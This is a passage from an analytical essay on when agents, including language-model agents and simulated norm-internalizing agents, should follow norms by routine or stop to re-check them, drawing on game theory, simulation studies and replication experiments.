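In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, some groups of smaller models that began with the conserving norm caught too little and starved, while groups that began with the selfish norm often survived longer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to agents sticking to their initial norm, since, unlike the simpler agents in the same study, they did not directly copy the strategies of more successful agents. But the lake stayed the same throughout each run, so the conserving norm had never worked there, and the experiment does not show how agents respond when a norm that once worked becomes harmful.

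The starting norm also mattered much less than the language model. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival and the starting norm for 2 percent. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents quickly adjusted how much they fished, cautiously raised it after about round 40 and often survived all 50 rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept voting for much the same level of fishing and typically collapsed after about 30 rounds.

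## Can non-compliers exploit agents that comply without thinking?

All members of a group may suffer if the whole group keeps an outdated norm, but when only some members keep a norm, the others can exploit them. Economists study this with the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Suppose ten agents can each put 1 unit into a pot. An organizer triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including any that contributed nothing. Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.3 to every agent, including its contributor, so an agent that withholds its unit ends up 0.7 better off than if it had contributed, whatever the others do.

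| Number of contributors | Each contributor earns | Each non-complier earns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | – |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Contributors can gain from the norm even though a non-complier always earns 1 more than a contributor. If nobody contributed, everyone would earn 0. When four agents contribute, they earn 0.2 each, while each of the six non-compliers earns six times as much. When only three contribute, they lose 0.1 each and would do better if nobody contributed.

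A routine contributor contributes in both cases because it never calculates its earnings. An agent that considered only its own gain in the current round would withhold in both cases, and also in a group where the other nine contribute. Not calculating makes routine contributors exploitable, but it also lets them cooperate. Ten of them earn 2 each, while ten agents that consider only their own current gain earn nothing.

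If conditions change and the organizer can only multiply the pot by 0.8, contributing becomes wasteful, as it was in the worst version of Abbink and colleagues' common account. Ten contributors lose 0.2 each. If one of them withholds, it earns 0.72 and the other nine lose 0.28 each. The withholder still gains at the others' expense, but the group's total loss falls from 2 to 1.8. An agent can therefore exploit those who comply with an obsolete norm while reducing the overall waste.

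### Self-interested learners in a market of internalizers

EMIL-I-A's designers tested what happens when internalizers share their simulated market with agents that care only about their own payoff. Each run had 50 agents and went through the changes of the Complex Loop. The number of EMIL-I-A agents varied from 0 to 50 in steps of ten. The rest estimated each action's value from experience and usually chose the one with the highest estimate.

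While a provider is sharing a service, it can't look for the services it needs itself. The learners found that sharing didn't benefit them. According to the designers, the learners always asked for services and never shared their own. This can't be literally true, because they chose a quarter of their actions at random, but they shared very little.

The percentage of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents. A transaction counted as successful if the provider delivered the quality that the client wanted, so the figure measures how well the whole market worked. The designers did not report what each type of agent earned, so their result doesn't show how much these internalizers lost to the learners.

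A simplified calculation gives an idea of the possible loss. Suppose every agent makes one request to a randomly chosen provider, EMIL-I-A agents always share, and learners always refuse:

| EMIL-I-A agents out of 50 | Requests that succeed | Services an EMIL-I-A agent receives for each one it provides | Share of all services that go to learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 25 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
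| 10 | 20% | 0.2 | 80% |

The burden on EMIL-I-A agents may have been heavier in the actual simulation, because clients that did not get adequate service kept searching and would have ended up with providers willing to share.

Punishment could limit this exploitation, since the learners do share when punishment is likely enough. A punisher in this market pays 1 to take 4 from a violator. Withholding gains an agent 0.7 in the ten-agent game, so a fine of 4 would make it unprofitable once the chance of being fined exceeded 17.5 percent. But the learners never punish anyone, because punishing costs them something and nobody penalizes them for leaving it to others. The internalizers therefore pay for all the enforcement. An EMIL-I-A agent also becomes less likely to punish as the number of violators grows, so non-compliers are safest where there are already many of them.

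### How costly norms spread alongside useful ones

In 2003, the economist Herbert Gintis explained why evolution might preserve the tendency to internalize norms even if it exposes people to exploitation. In his model, people inherit a general capacity to internalize the norms that others teach them, rather than an attachment to particular norms. This capacity spreads if most of those norms benefit the people who follow them. A norm that harms its followers more than it benefits them can then spread too, because people acquire it in the same way.

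For example, suppose a community teaches ten norms. Nine each improve a person's prospects by 1, and the tenth, which demands sacrifices for others, reduces them by 4. Someone who internalizes all ten gains 5, and someone who cannot internalize norms gains nothing. Someone who internalized only the nine useful norms would gain 9, but they would have to work out what each norm was worth, which internalizers largely avoid doing.

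The same reasoning applies to norms that become obsolete. If four of the nine useful norms stopped bringing any benefit, a person who internalized everything would still gain 1 overall. The capacity to internalize norms would remain worth having, and the useless norms would persist with it. People would do better without the capacity only if enough norms became obsolete at once.

Gintis expected norms that disadvantage individuals to usually help the group, because groups with harmful norms tend to lose out to other groups. This could explain why people contribute to public goods, but competition between groups works slowly, so it offers little protection against a norm that has only recently become harmful. As Andrighetto and colleagues describe his view, internalization helped early humans adapt to rapid social change because it could alter their goals much faster than genetic evolution.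 Internalization might still be too slow for a change that happens within one person's lifetime.

### Cooperating without looking at the temptation

Agents that don't reconsider may also get something in return for their losses, because others can rely on them. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. We are impressed by a colleague who agrees immediately and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has. They model this with the envelope game, in which two players go through the following steps in each round:

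1. Player 1 receives a sealed envelope that states how much it could earn by defecting. The amount is low with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and otherwise high.
2. Player 1 decides whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both decisions, continues the relationship or ends it. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

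| What player 1 does | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Defects when the temptation is low | low | *d* |
| Defects when the temptation is high | high | *d* |

Both temptations are greater than *a*, which is positive. Player 2 gains from cooperation, so *b* is positive, and suffers from defection, so *d* is negative. The harm is large enough to make *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* negative. Player 2 would therefore rather have no partner than one that cooperates only when the temptation is low.

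A player 1 that always cooperates can expect to earn *a*/(1 − *w*) over the whole relationship. Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks. A player 1 that looks will lose the relationship anyway, so it might as well defect, and on average it will earn the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *p* × low + (1 − *p*) × high.

If player 2 leaves only after a defection, player 1 can look safely. It will then defect whenever the temptation is worth more than the relationship. Cooperating after looking is therefore an equilibrium only if

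*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ high.

This is harder to satisfy, because the relationship has to be worth more than the greatest temptation and not just the average one. Take *a* = 1, a low temptation of 2, a high one of 10 and *p* = 0.9, so that the average temptation is 2.8:

| Chance of another round, *w* | Value of the relationship | Can player 1 be relied on if it doesn't look? | Can it be relied on if it looks? |
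|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | No | No |
| 0.8 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Not looking changes the outcome in the middle row, where the temptation is occasionally worth more than the relationship. A player 1 that doesn't look sometimes misses a chance to earn 10, but it keeps a partner that would otherwise have left.

In a third equilibrium, which exists whatever the numbers are, player 1 always defects and player 2 always leaves. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by learning or evolution. These populations ended up close to one of the three equilibria, depending on the payoffs and the starting mix. Players can therefore end up not looking without understanding the game, just because they feel that looking would be wrong. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) make a similar argument in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated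 Game* for a one-off game in which not looking makes someone a more attractive partner.

### Do observers reward people for not calculating?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating the cost when others could see how they decided. One experiment let participants choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and the other measured how long they spent considering the cost. If people skipped the calculation only to save effort, being observed shouldn't have made a difference. Observers also trusted people who cooperated without calculating more than those who calculated first, and the people who hadn't calculated were in fact more trustworthy.

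In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments, testing one central result from each paper. They tested the result from Jordan and colleagues with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 originally, and did not find a significant effect. This casts doubt on that result, but not necessarily on the others in Jordan and colleagues' paper.

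In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs. The first member of each pair could pay to help the victim of a cheat, and could check the price before deciding. The second member then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The researchers tripled this amount, and the first member chose how much to return. In half the pairs, the second member knew whether the first had checked the price.

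Of those who knew that their partner would find out, 69 percent checked, compared with 78 percent of the others. The results for people who chose to help were as follows:

| | Helpers who did not check the price | Helpers who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their money that observers entrusted | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share that helpers returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

Helpers who didn't check were clearly more trustworthy, but observers made little use of this. The difference between how much they entrusted to helpers who checked and to those who didn't was not statistically significant, although a preplanned Bayesian analysis gave it some support. Among participants who understood the instructions best, the difference was 5.6 percentage points and just reached significance.

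Even if the smaller difference is real, the reward for not checking is small. After tripling, a helper who didn't check would receive extra money equal to about 8 percent of the observer's starting money. In the envelope game, player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks, but here observers entrusted most of their money to people who had looked, and most people looked even when they knew their partner would find out.

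However, perhaps we should not expect not looking to matter much in this experiment. Hoffman and colleagues predict that people will mind a partner who calculates only if defection is sometimes very tempting and does serious harm. The experiment took place online, lasted six minutes and involved small sums of money, so a partner's defection could do participants little harm.

Engeler and Raihani found no such benefit for people who punished a cheat without checking what it would cost them. Observers entrusted slightly less to them than to punishers who had checked (48.8 percent compared with 51.5 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that enforces norms without considering the expense, as EMIL-I-A does, may therefore gain no trust by doing so. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as punishing without looking and argue that it has another advantage, deterring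 people from doing wrong, which these experiments did not test.

### When firmness does not pay

The argument for not looking works only if player 1 cannot look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues think this is realistic because people who calculate take longer to answer, ask revealing questions and sometimes blush. A program shows no physical signs such as blushing, and it can finish a calculation before anyone notices a delay.

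In the example with *w* = 0.8, a player 1 that always looks secretly, cooperates when the temptation is low and defects when it is high can expect to earn 6.8, compared with 5 if it never looks. If *b* is 1 and *d* is −20, player 2 can then expect to lose 3.9. With these numbers, looking no longer benefits player 1 once player 2 detects about one look in seven and leaves each time it does. But if looks are completely invisible, player 2 has no reason to believe that any partner is firm.

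Observers must also be free to choose their partners. In the ten-agent game, the organizer divides the pot among everyone, so a reliable contributor cannot attract better partners or get away from the non-compliers. In the EMIL-I-A market, clients ask the nearest provider on a list, so a reputation for sharing with everyone does not bring a provider better clients.

The envelope game also doesn't test whether non-compliers can exploit a firm agent. Player 2 can only continue or leave, and until player 2 leaves, player 1 earns *a* in every round in which player 1 cooperates. If player 2 could also take player 1's help and give nothing back, it could easily exploit a player 1 that cooperated regardless. A reputation for never refusing attracts people who want something for nothing as well as people who value a reliable partner.

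Hoffman and colleagues point out that not looking makes sense only for a given distribution of temptations. A person in love should ignore a single tempting alternative, but may fall out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful, because success permanently changes their alternatives. In the numerical example, if the chance of a low temptation fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the average temptation would rise from 2.8 to 5.2. That is more than the relationship is worth, so player 1 should stop cooperating. But a player that never opens the envelopes can't learn from them that the temptations have grown. It needs another source of information, which it has to consult without making its partner suspicious.

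Firm compliance also doesn't make the norm itself good. If cooperation starts to harm player 2, so that *b* becomes negative, player 2 will leave however reliable player 1 is, which at least ends the harmful behaviour. But if the harm falls on outsiders, the relationship continues. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and each act of cooperation reduces a third party's payoff by 3. Both players still want to continue, and the more firmly player 1 complies, the longer the damage lasts.

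Hoffman and colleagues make a similar point about taboos, such as the taboo on weighing a human life against money. People who refuse even to consider such trade-offs gain others' trust, but society as a whole is worse off because it never considers some options. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that policies which forbid these trade-offs, such as bans on euthanasia, are bad for society overall. This conclusion goes further than their model supports. The model explains why people might defend a taboo whether or not it is useful, but the value of a particular ban depends on what would happen without it.

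However, an agent can be firm without ignoring harm to others. Hoffman and colleagues note that we want politicians to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their chances of re-election. A partner is unreliable when it attends to its own temptations. In another of Engeler and Raihani's experiments, people knew the price of helping and could check how much good their help would do. Observers entrusted 61.5 percent of their money to helpers who checked and 63.1 percent to those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent may therefore lose little or no trust by checking whether a norm still helps anyone, even where it would lose trust by checking how much it must give up to follow the norm.

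### Routines that stop when others stop complying

An agent can also protect itself with a conditional routine, which it follows only as long as enough others comply. This requires it to count what others do, but not to weigh costs and benefits each time. In the ten-agent game with a tripled pot, suppose that all agents with a routine use the same rule:

| Rule | One agent always withholds | Seven agents always withhold | One agent withholds once by mistake |
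|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | It earns 2.7 in every round | The three contributors lose 0.1 each in every round | Everyone carries on |
| Contribute if at least three others did last time | It earns 2.7 in every round | The three lose 0.1 each once, then stop | Everyone carries on |
| Contribute only if all the others did last time | It earns 2.7 once, then nothing | The three lose 0.1 each once, then stop | Contributions collapse |

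The middle rule prevents lasting losses but not exploitation. As long as at least four agents contribute, the rest can free-ride. The strict rule makes exploitation unprofitable if the chance of another round is above about 26 percent, because a withholder gains 0.7 once and then forgoes 2 in every later round. But under the strict rule, a single mistake can end cooperation. If each agent withholds by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, somebody will do so in almost one round in ten, so cooperation will last only about ten rounds on average. A rule that tolerates one or two withholders is more robust, but it lets one or two agents free-ride permanently.

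EMIL-I-A's routine is also conditional, because unpunished violations lower a norm's salience, but the agent's earnings don't affect when the routine stops. In the ten-agent game each agent has nine neighbours. With the weights given earlier, and with cues as counts, a contributor's salience falls only if at least five of them violate the norm unpunished. Four non-compliers can therefore earn 1.8 each per round indefinitely, while the six contributors earn 0.8 each. If a fifth agent stops contributing, the remaining five still earn 0.5 each, but their salience begins to fall. Eventually they go back to deliberating, find that nobody punishes violations, and stop contributing. Everyone then earns 0, which leaves those five worse off than when they followed the norm.

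A better rule might be for a provider in the storage network to grant requests without considering what it could gain by refusing, but to stop serving clients that never provide anything themselves. Non-compliers could not exploit such a provider for long, and its partners would not have to worry that it might drop them for a better offer. Among people, however, keeping count can itself damage trust. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people took offence when a close friend immediately returned a favour, but not when a stranger did. An agent that records every exchange might therefore seem less committed than one that reacts only to a long run of refusals.

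Conditional routines protect agents from other agents' behaviour, but not from a change in what the norm achieves. If the organizer can only multiply the pot by 0.8 and all ten agents still contribute, they will keep doing so even under the strict rule, and each will lose 0.2 per round. Under that rule, a single agent that withheld its contribution, even out of selfishness, would end everyone's losses by causing the others to stop too.

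## Do the savings in thought repay the losses?

Routine compliance is worth having only if the thought it saves while a norm is sound outweighs the losses after the norm goes bad. The simulations described so far do not measure that saving. Epstein's ring model records how many neighbours an agent surveys but does not penalise the agent for surveying them. EMIL-I-A's designers wanted automatic compliance to save calculation but acknowledge that their experiments do not show that it does. They expect that it would and propose to test this in a different scenario.

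In this market, a routine may well save the agent little thought. The agent skips only a simple comparison between the chance of punishment and its tolerance for risk. It still has to update the norm's salience at every step, which is probably more work. A routine would save more thought for an agent that deliberates by planning many moves ahead or writing out pages of reasoning.

### How often should an agent check?

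An invented model illustrates how the savings and losses trade off. Suppose an agent follows a norm by routine but stops every *T* steps to check whether the norm still serves its purpose. Each check costs *c* and always gives the right answer. Changes that make the norm obsolete arrive at random, at a low rate of *m* per step, and the agent loses *L* on every step on which it follows an obsolete norm. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so the agent follows the obsolete norm for about *T*/2 steps before it finds out and adopts a replacement. Its average cost per step is therefore about

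*c*/*T* + *mLT*/2.

Checking more often raises the cost of thought, *c*/*T*, and checking less often raises the cost of obsolete norms, *mLT*/2. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

best interval *T* = √(2*c*/(*mL*)), at a cost of √(2*cmL*) per step.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it checks whether a norm still fits the environment and 10 points for each step it follows an obsolete norm. If the environment changes once every 1,000 steps on average, the agent should check about every 14 steps. It then loses about 0.14 points per step, compared with about 1 if it checks at every step. An agent that never checks loses nothing until the first change and 10 points per step afterward, which averages about 9 points per step over 10,000 steps. In this example, routine avoids most of the loss from constant checking, but only if the agent still checks periodically.

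| Cost of a check | Loss per step from an obsolete norm | Average time between changes | Best interval | Cost per step at that interval | Cost per step of always checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 steps | 14 steps | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 steps | 45 steps | 0.045 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 steps | 45 steps | 0.45 | 10 |

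An agent should check at every step only if the effort of a check is less than *mL*, the loss it can expect from skipping one. In the first row *mL* is 0.01, so the effort would have to fall by a factor of 100 before checking at every step made sense.

The agent doesn't need to know the rate of change precisely. Suppose it checks every 14 steps because it expects a change once in 1,000 steps, but changes come once in 100. Its total loss is about 0.78 per step. That is more than the 0.45 it would lose at the ideal interval, but less than it would lose by always checking. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total loss by only 25 percent.

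An EMIL-I-A agent drops a routine when salience falls, not at scheduled checks, so its losses depend on how long it takes to adapt. If it takes *D* steps to abandon an obsolete norm, it loses *mLD* per step on average. This is better than constant deliberation only if *D* is less than *c*/(*mL*), which is 100 steps with the numbers in the first row. In the earlier example where salience fell by 0.02 per step, the agent took 50 steps to drop its routine. It would therefore lose 0.5 per step, half as much as with constant deliberation but more than three times as much as with a check every 14 steps.

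In the Complex Loop, the designers changed conditions three times in 20,000 steps, and after the first change the agents took up to 3,000 steps to switch norms. If every change caused a 3,000-step lag and agents without routines would have switched at once, the routine would be worthwhile only when the loss from a step under the wrong norm was less than about 2.2 times the saving from skipping one deliberation. But the routine caused only part of the lag, so the actual limit is higher.

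The model also assumes that an agent can stop its losses as soon as it discovers them. In a coordination trap it can't, so checking gains it nothing until others are ready to switch too. If partners trust an agent less when they see it reconsider, *c* should include that loss of trust.

### What a check costs

In a person, *c* is hard to measure. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods. Economists treat the cost of thinking as the value of whatever else the person could have been doing, and measure it by how much people will pay to avoid a mentally demanding task. Cognitive scientists count the processing steps in a decision, often using response time as the measure. These measures can disagree. People also dislike making mistakes, so someone who pays to avoid a hard task may be avoiding errors rather than effort.

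Some of the effort of deciding comes before a person weighs the options. They first have to see that the situation calls for a decision, then choose how to approach it. Schulze and colleagues point out that estimating how much thought a problem deserves also takes effort, which most research has ignored. An agent that asks at every step whether to deliberate may use up much of the effort it hoped to save. Deliberating on a fixed schedule avoids this, and the small loss from a poorly chosen interval suggests that a rough schedule is good enough.

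Schulze and colleagues note that repeating a strategy can turn it into a habit that takes less effort. If practice makes following a norm easier but reconsidering it takes as much effort as before, reconsidering will seem increasingly hard by comparison, even though the loss from an obsolete norm hasn't shrunk.

### When a check can give the wrong answer

An agent that reconsiders a norm may drop it when it should have kept it. The economist Ronald Heiner proposed a test in 1983 for whether an agent should allow itself such exceptions, and Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, restates it. Let π be the probability that an exception is right on a given occasion. The agent makes the exception with probability *r* when it is right and with probability *f* when it is wrong. A rightly made exception gains *g*, and a wrongly made one loses *l*. Allowing exceptions pays if

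π*rg* − (1 − π)*fl* > 0,

or, rearranged,

*r*/*f* > ((1 − π)/π) × (*l*/*g*).

The left side measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of occasion apart, and the right side is the least it needs. If an exception is right 5 percent of the time and the gain equals the loss, the right side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The agent must be more than 19 times likelier to make the exception when it is right than when it is wrong. This is what the condition demands of an agent that catches 90 percent of the occasions when an exception is right:

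| How often an exception is right | Required ratio *r*/*f*, if gain equals loss | Highest acceptable rate of wrong exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 22.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9% |

An agent that judges nine occasions out of ten correctly, whether or not they call for an exception, has a ratio of 9. If an exception is right on only 5 percent of occasions, this agent should never make it. The agent would recognize most of those occasions, but it would also misjudge a tenth of the other 95 percent, so its wrong exceptions would outnumber its right ones. The required ratio is 19 if a wrong exception loses as much as a right one gains, and 76 if it loses four times as much.

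The same arithmetic limits how much an agent can gain by checking often. In the model above, if an agent checks every 14 steps, the norm has become obsolete on only about 1.4 percent of checks. If dropping a sound norm does as much harm as keeping an obsolete one, an "obsolete" signal justifies dropping the norm only if the signal is about 70 times more likely when the norm is obsolete than when it is sound. A noisy check may not be that reliable. The agent could wait until several checks agree, which reduces false alarms but makes it slower to drop an obsolete norm. EMIL-I-A's strict conditions for dropping a routine have a similar effect.

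Heiner argued that agents become less reliable as their environment becomes more volatile, so fewer exceptions pass the test. Langlois describes the resulting prediction as a spectrum. In a stable environment, an agent has no need to vary its behaviour. As the environment starts to change, the agent benefits from flexibility. But once the changes exceed its ability to interpret them, it does better to follow a fixed rule again.

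An agent that can't track a changing environment well may do better with a safer fixed rule than with its old one. Langlois gives an example in which an agent can choose one of three actions, which earns 3 if it matches the environment and 0 if it doesn't, or a fourth action that always earns 2. If the environment never changes, the agent should keep repeating the action that matches it. If the environment changes and the agent can match it less than two thirds of the time, it should always take the fourth action. In the storage network, a provider that can't tell whether capacity is ample or scarce might serve at most three clients at all times. It would turn some clients away needlessly when capacity was ample, but its service would never become extremely slow, as it can under "always share" when capacity is scarce.

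The condition identifies which exceptions would benefit an agent but doesn't explain how the agent could know its own error rates. Langlois mentions a possible answer, which is that agents who allow themselves too many exceptions do worse and either disappear or copy more successful rivals. This selection takes time, and the error rates may change before it is complete.

### Competition between deliberators and automatic agents

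Whether deliberation is worthwhile can also depend on how many other agents deliberate. Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated a population of agents that search for food. At each step, an agent acts automatically or deliberately, with a probability it inherits from its parent. An agent acting automatically eats everything it finds, while one acting deliberately works out how much to eat now and how much to store. But if the two reach the same food at once, the one acting automatically takes it all because it acts faster.

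Deliberation in this model takes no effort, but agents that deliberate lose contested food. Deliberation is therefore an advantage only when agents rarely meet and food is scarce enough to be worth storing. Automatic behaviour did better in larger populations, which had more contests, and in richer environments, where stores mattered less. Tomlin and colleagues then let the population grow when its members did well. Small populations evolved to deliberate and grew as a result, but growth brought more contests, and automatic behaviour returned. In another version, well-fed deliberators made the environment richer, as new technology might. In some environments this produced endless cycles. Abundant food removed the advantage of deliberation, so automatic agents spread, the environment declined, and deliberation became an advantage again.

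*Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) reduces this to a few equations. An agent that eats an amount *z* on one step benefits by *z*/(*a* + *z*), so each extra bite is worth less than the one before. If *a* = 0.15 and food comes in units of 1, eating a unit at once is worth 0.87, while spreading it over five steps is worth 2.86, or 3.3 times as much. If food arrives once in five steps, automatic agents therefore have to obtain more than three times as much as deliberators to do better. If it arrives on nine steps out of ten, there are few gaps for deliberators to fill, and their advantage shrinks to about 10 percent.

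The equations give different outcomes depending on the availability of food and the speed advantage of automatic agents:

| | Automatic agents have a small advantage in contests | Automatic agents have a large advantage in contests |
|---|---|---|
| **Food is scarce** | Deliberators take over | Whichever type starts out common enough takes over |
| **Food is plentiful** | The two types coexist | Automatic agents take over |

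Where food is scarce and contests are one-sided, a population can get stuck with automatic behaviour, because a few deliberators would lose most of their food to the majority. Toupo and colleagues also found that the population cycles between automatic and deliberative behaviour only when the environment responds slowly. In one set of examples, competition intensified as deliberators became more common, and cycles occurred only if this took more than about 104 of the model's time units. When the environment responded faster, the two types settled into a stable mix.

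*Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing* (Rand, Tomlin and colleagues, 2017) presents models without food. In the simplest one, a deliberator earns 1 minus a penalty for thinking, and an automatic agent earns 1 minus a penalty for inflexibility. Both penalties can change as deliberators become more common. With enough delay in that feedback, the population again cycled under a wide range of assumptions, so the cycles in the earlier models are less likely to be peculiar to foraging.

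None of these three models contains a norm, because no agent in them expects others to behave in a certain way or punishes those who don't. Two of the models, one by Tomlin and colleagues and one by Toupo and colleagues, represent only how agents obtain and use a resource. The payoffs in the third, more general model could stand for almost any decision. The models can show why a population might stop deliberating, but not how long it would keep an obsolete norm.

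Rand and colleagues review two earlier models, by Bear and Rand and their colleagues, that are more relevant because they concern cooperation. Agents play prisoner's dilemmas that only sometimes have future consequences. An agent can act by default without knowing which kind of game it is in, or give up some payoff to find out. If games with future consequences are common enough, agents evolve to cooperate by default. When the sacrifice happens to be small, they find out which kind of game it is, and refuse to cooperate if it has no future consequences.

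Suppose one game in five has no future rounds and refusing to cooperate in such a game gains 1. An agent that cooperates by default can then expect to gain 0.2 by finding out which kind of game it is in, so it should deliberate whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 0.2. Deliberation here lets the agent keep what it would have given up by cooperating, at its partner's expense, rather than correcting a harmful norm, so the agent's gain overstates the benefit to the pair. These populations settled into a stable mixture of default and deliberate behaviour without cycling.

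### Who benefits when some agents think?

Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, added a way for deliberators to gain or lose from contact with automatic agents. Let *x* be the share of decisions in the population that agents make deliberately, and *c* the cost of deliberating. In a population where everyone affects everyone else, the payoffs are

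deliberating: 1 − *c* + *w*(1 − *x*)

acting automatically: *x*.

Automatic agents earn more as *x* rises because deliberators improve the environment for everyone. Mosleh and colleagues give the example of irrigation, which makes harvests more reliable and so reduces the need to plan for drought. The number *w* is positive if deliberators profit from automatic agents, for instance by selling them things they buy on impulse. It is negative if automatic agents hinder deliberators, for instance by taking resources while deliberators are still thinking.

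Neither way of deciding has an advantage when the two payoffs are equal. Setting 1 − *c* + *w*(1 − *x*) equal to *x* and solving for *x* gives

*x* = 1 − *c*/(1 + *w*).

If *w* is greater than −1, the population tends to return to this balance, because deliberating pays less than acting automatically when *x* is higher and more when it is lower. With *c* = 0.3, the balance is as follows:

| Effect of automatic agents on deliberators, *w* | Share of decisions made deliberately | Payoff to everyone |
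|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.8 |

At equilibrium, thinking gives an individual no net advantage. Automatic agents earn as much as deliberators because they benefit from the improved environment without the effort of deliberating. The last column also seems to imply that exploiting automatic agents raises everyone's payoff, including the victims'. This happens because *w* changes only the deliberators' payoff, so the model doesn't subtract their gains from anyone else's.

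The result changes if the gain comes out of the automatic agents' earnings, because an automatic agent then loses *wx* and the balance becomes *x* = 1 − *c* + *w*. With *c* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.2, agents in the original model deliberate over 75 percent of decisions and earn 0.75 each. With the transfer, they deliberate over 90 percent and earn 0.72. The extra thinking protects each agent from being the victim, but the population as a whole loses more through it than it gains. How far exploitation drives out automatic behaviour, and whether anyone is better off for it, therefore depends on whether the gain is assumed to come from the automatic agents.

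Mosleh and colleagues mainly studied how agents affect one another over longer distances. They placed agents on a ring and compared effects that reached only immediate neighbours with effects that reached everyone. When automatic agents hindered deliberators, almost any kind of wider connection substantially reduced deliberation. Sharing one environment reduced it because deliberators' improvements reached automatic agents everywhere. When effects were local, deliberators tended to live near other deliberators and kept more of the benefit.

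This model doesn't contain norms either, but checking whether a norm is obsolete is a similar service to others. In the invented checking model, suppose 50 agents follow the same norm and one agent's check can inform them all. Together they lose 500 per step under an obsolete norm, so the group does best if someone checks about every two steps. If they take turns, each agent checks once in about 100 steps, and the total loss, including thought, is about 0.02 per agent per step, compared with 0.14 if each checks for itself every 14 steps. But any agent that skips its turn avoids all the thought a check requires and bears only a fiftieth of the resulting loss. If one agent does all the checking, it loses about 0.5 per step to thought alone, so it would do better to check only as often as its own losses justify.

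### Rare but drastic changes

If the members of a group all rely on each other to think, it's possible that nobody does. *Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) describes Hal Whitehead and Pete Richerson's model of how this might destroy a population. Individuals in the model can learn for themselves or copy others, which takes less effort. Earlier models had predicted a lasting mixture of the two. Whitehead and Richerson instead studied environments with "red noise", in which most of the variation comes from large, infrequent changes, a pattern they consider typical of many historical records.

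During long stable periods, conformist copying beats individual learning because what the majority does is still roughly right. Individual learners become rare, and behaviour gradually becomes less suited to the environment. When a large change comes, too few individuals can work out a new response, and the others have nobody useful to copy. Jones mentions the Maya and the Norse settlers of Greenland as possible historical cases. The Norse lived much as they had in Scandinavia while the climate grew harsher, and did not adopt the more effective methods of the Inuit.

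The checking model shows why quiet periods are misleading. Suppose a change comes once in 10,000 steps on average, and the agent then loses 1,000 units per step until it responds. If each check uses 1 unit, the agent should still check every 4 or 5 steps, even though more than 2,000 checks in a row will typically find nothing. Before the change comes, an agent that stops checking saves about 2,200 units and looks more successful than one that keeps checking. It loses this advantage if it then takes more than four or five steps to respond. Learning or selection that rewards recent success will therefore remove the careful agents before they are needed.

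Even this understates the danger, because the model adds up losses as if an agent could always recover in the next quiet period, and a population that dies out cannot. When a single failure may be final, an agent should check more often than the formula recommends.

Copying does less damage if people copy those who are doing well instead of the majority. A better response discovered by a few people can then spread quickly, whereas conformists would ignore it until many others had adopted it. Whitehead recommends encouraging individual learning and copying people who have shown that they can live with current conditions. The biologist Luke Rendell finds it plausible that conformity contributes to collapse, but he told Jones that researchers lack the data on human behaviour to test such models. The Maya and the Norse illustrate the mechanism but don't confirm it, since war, disease or the climate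 alone might explain either case. The model also covers copied behaviour in general and doesn't include the approval and punishment that often support a norm, which would probably make copying still more persistent.

### When reusing experience pays for a language-model agent

For language-model agents, the gains and losses from a routine can be estimated from test results. In the experiment on silent tool changes by Xu and colleagues, reusing experience raised success if the tool was unchanged and usually lowered it if the tool had changed. An agent that always reuses its experience does better than one that starts afresh if the share of tasks for which that experience is outdated is below

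(success with valid experience − success without experience) ÷ (success with valid experience − success with outdated experience).

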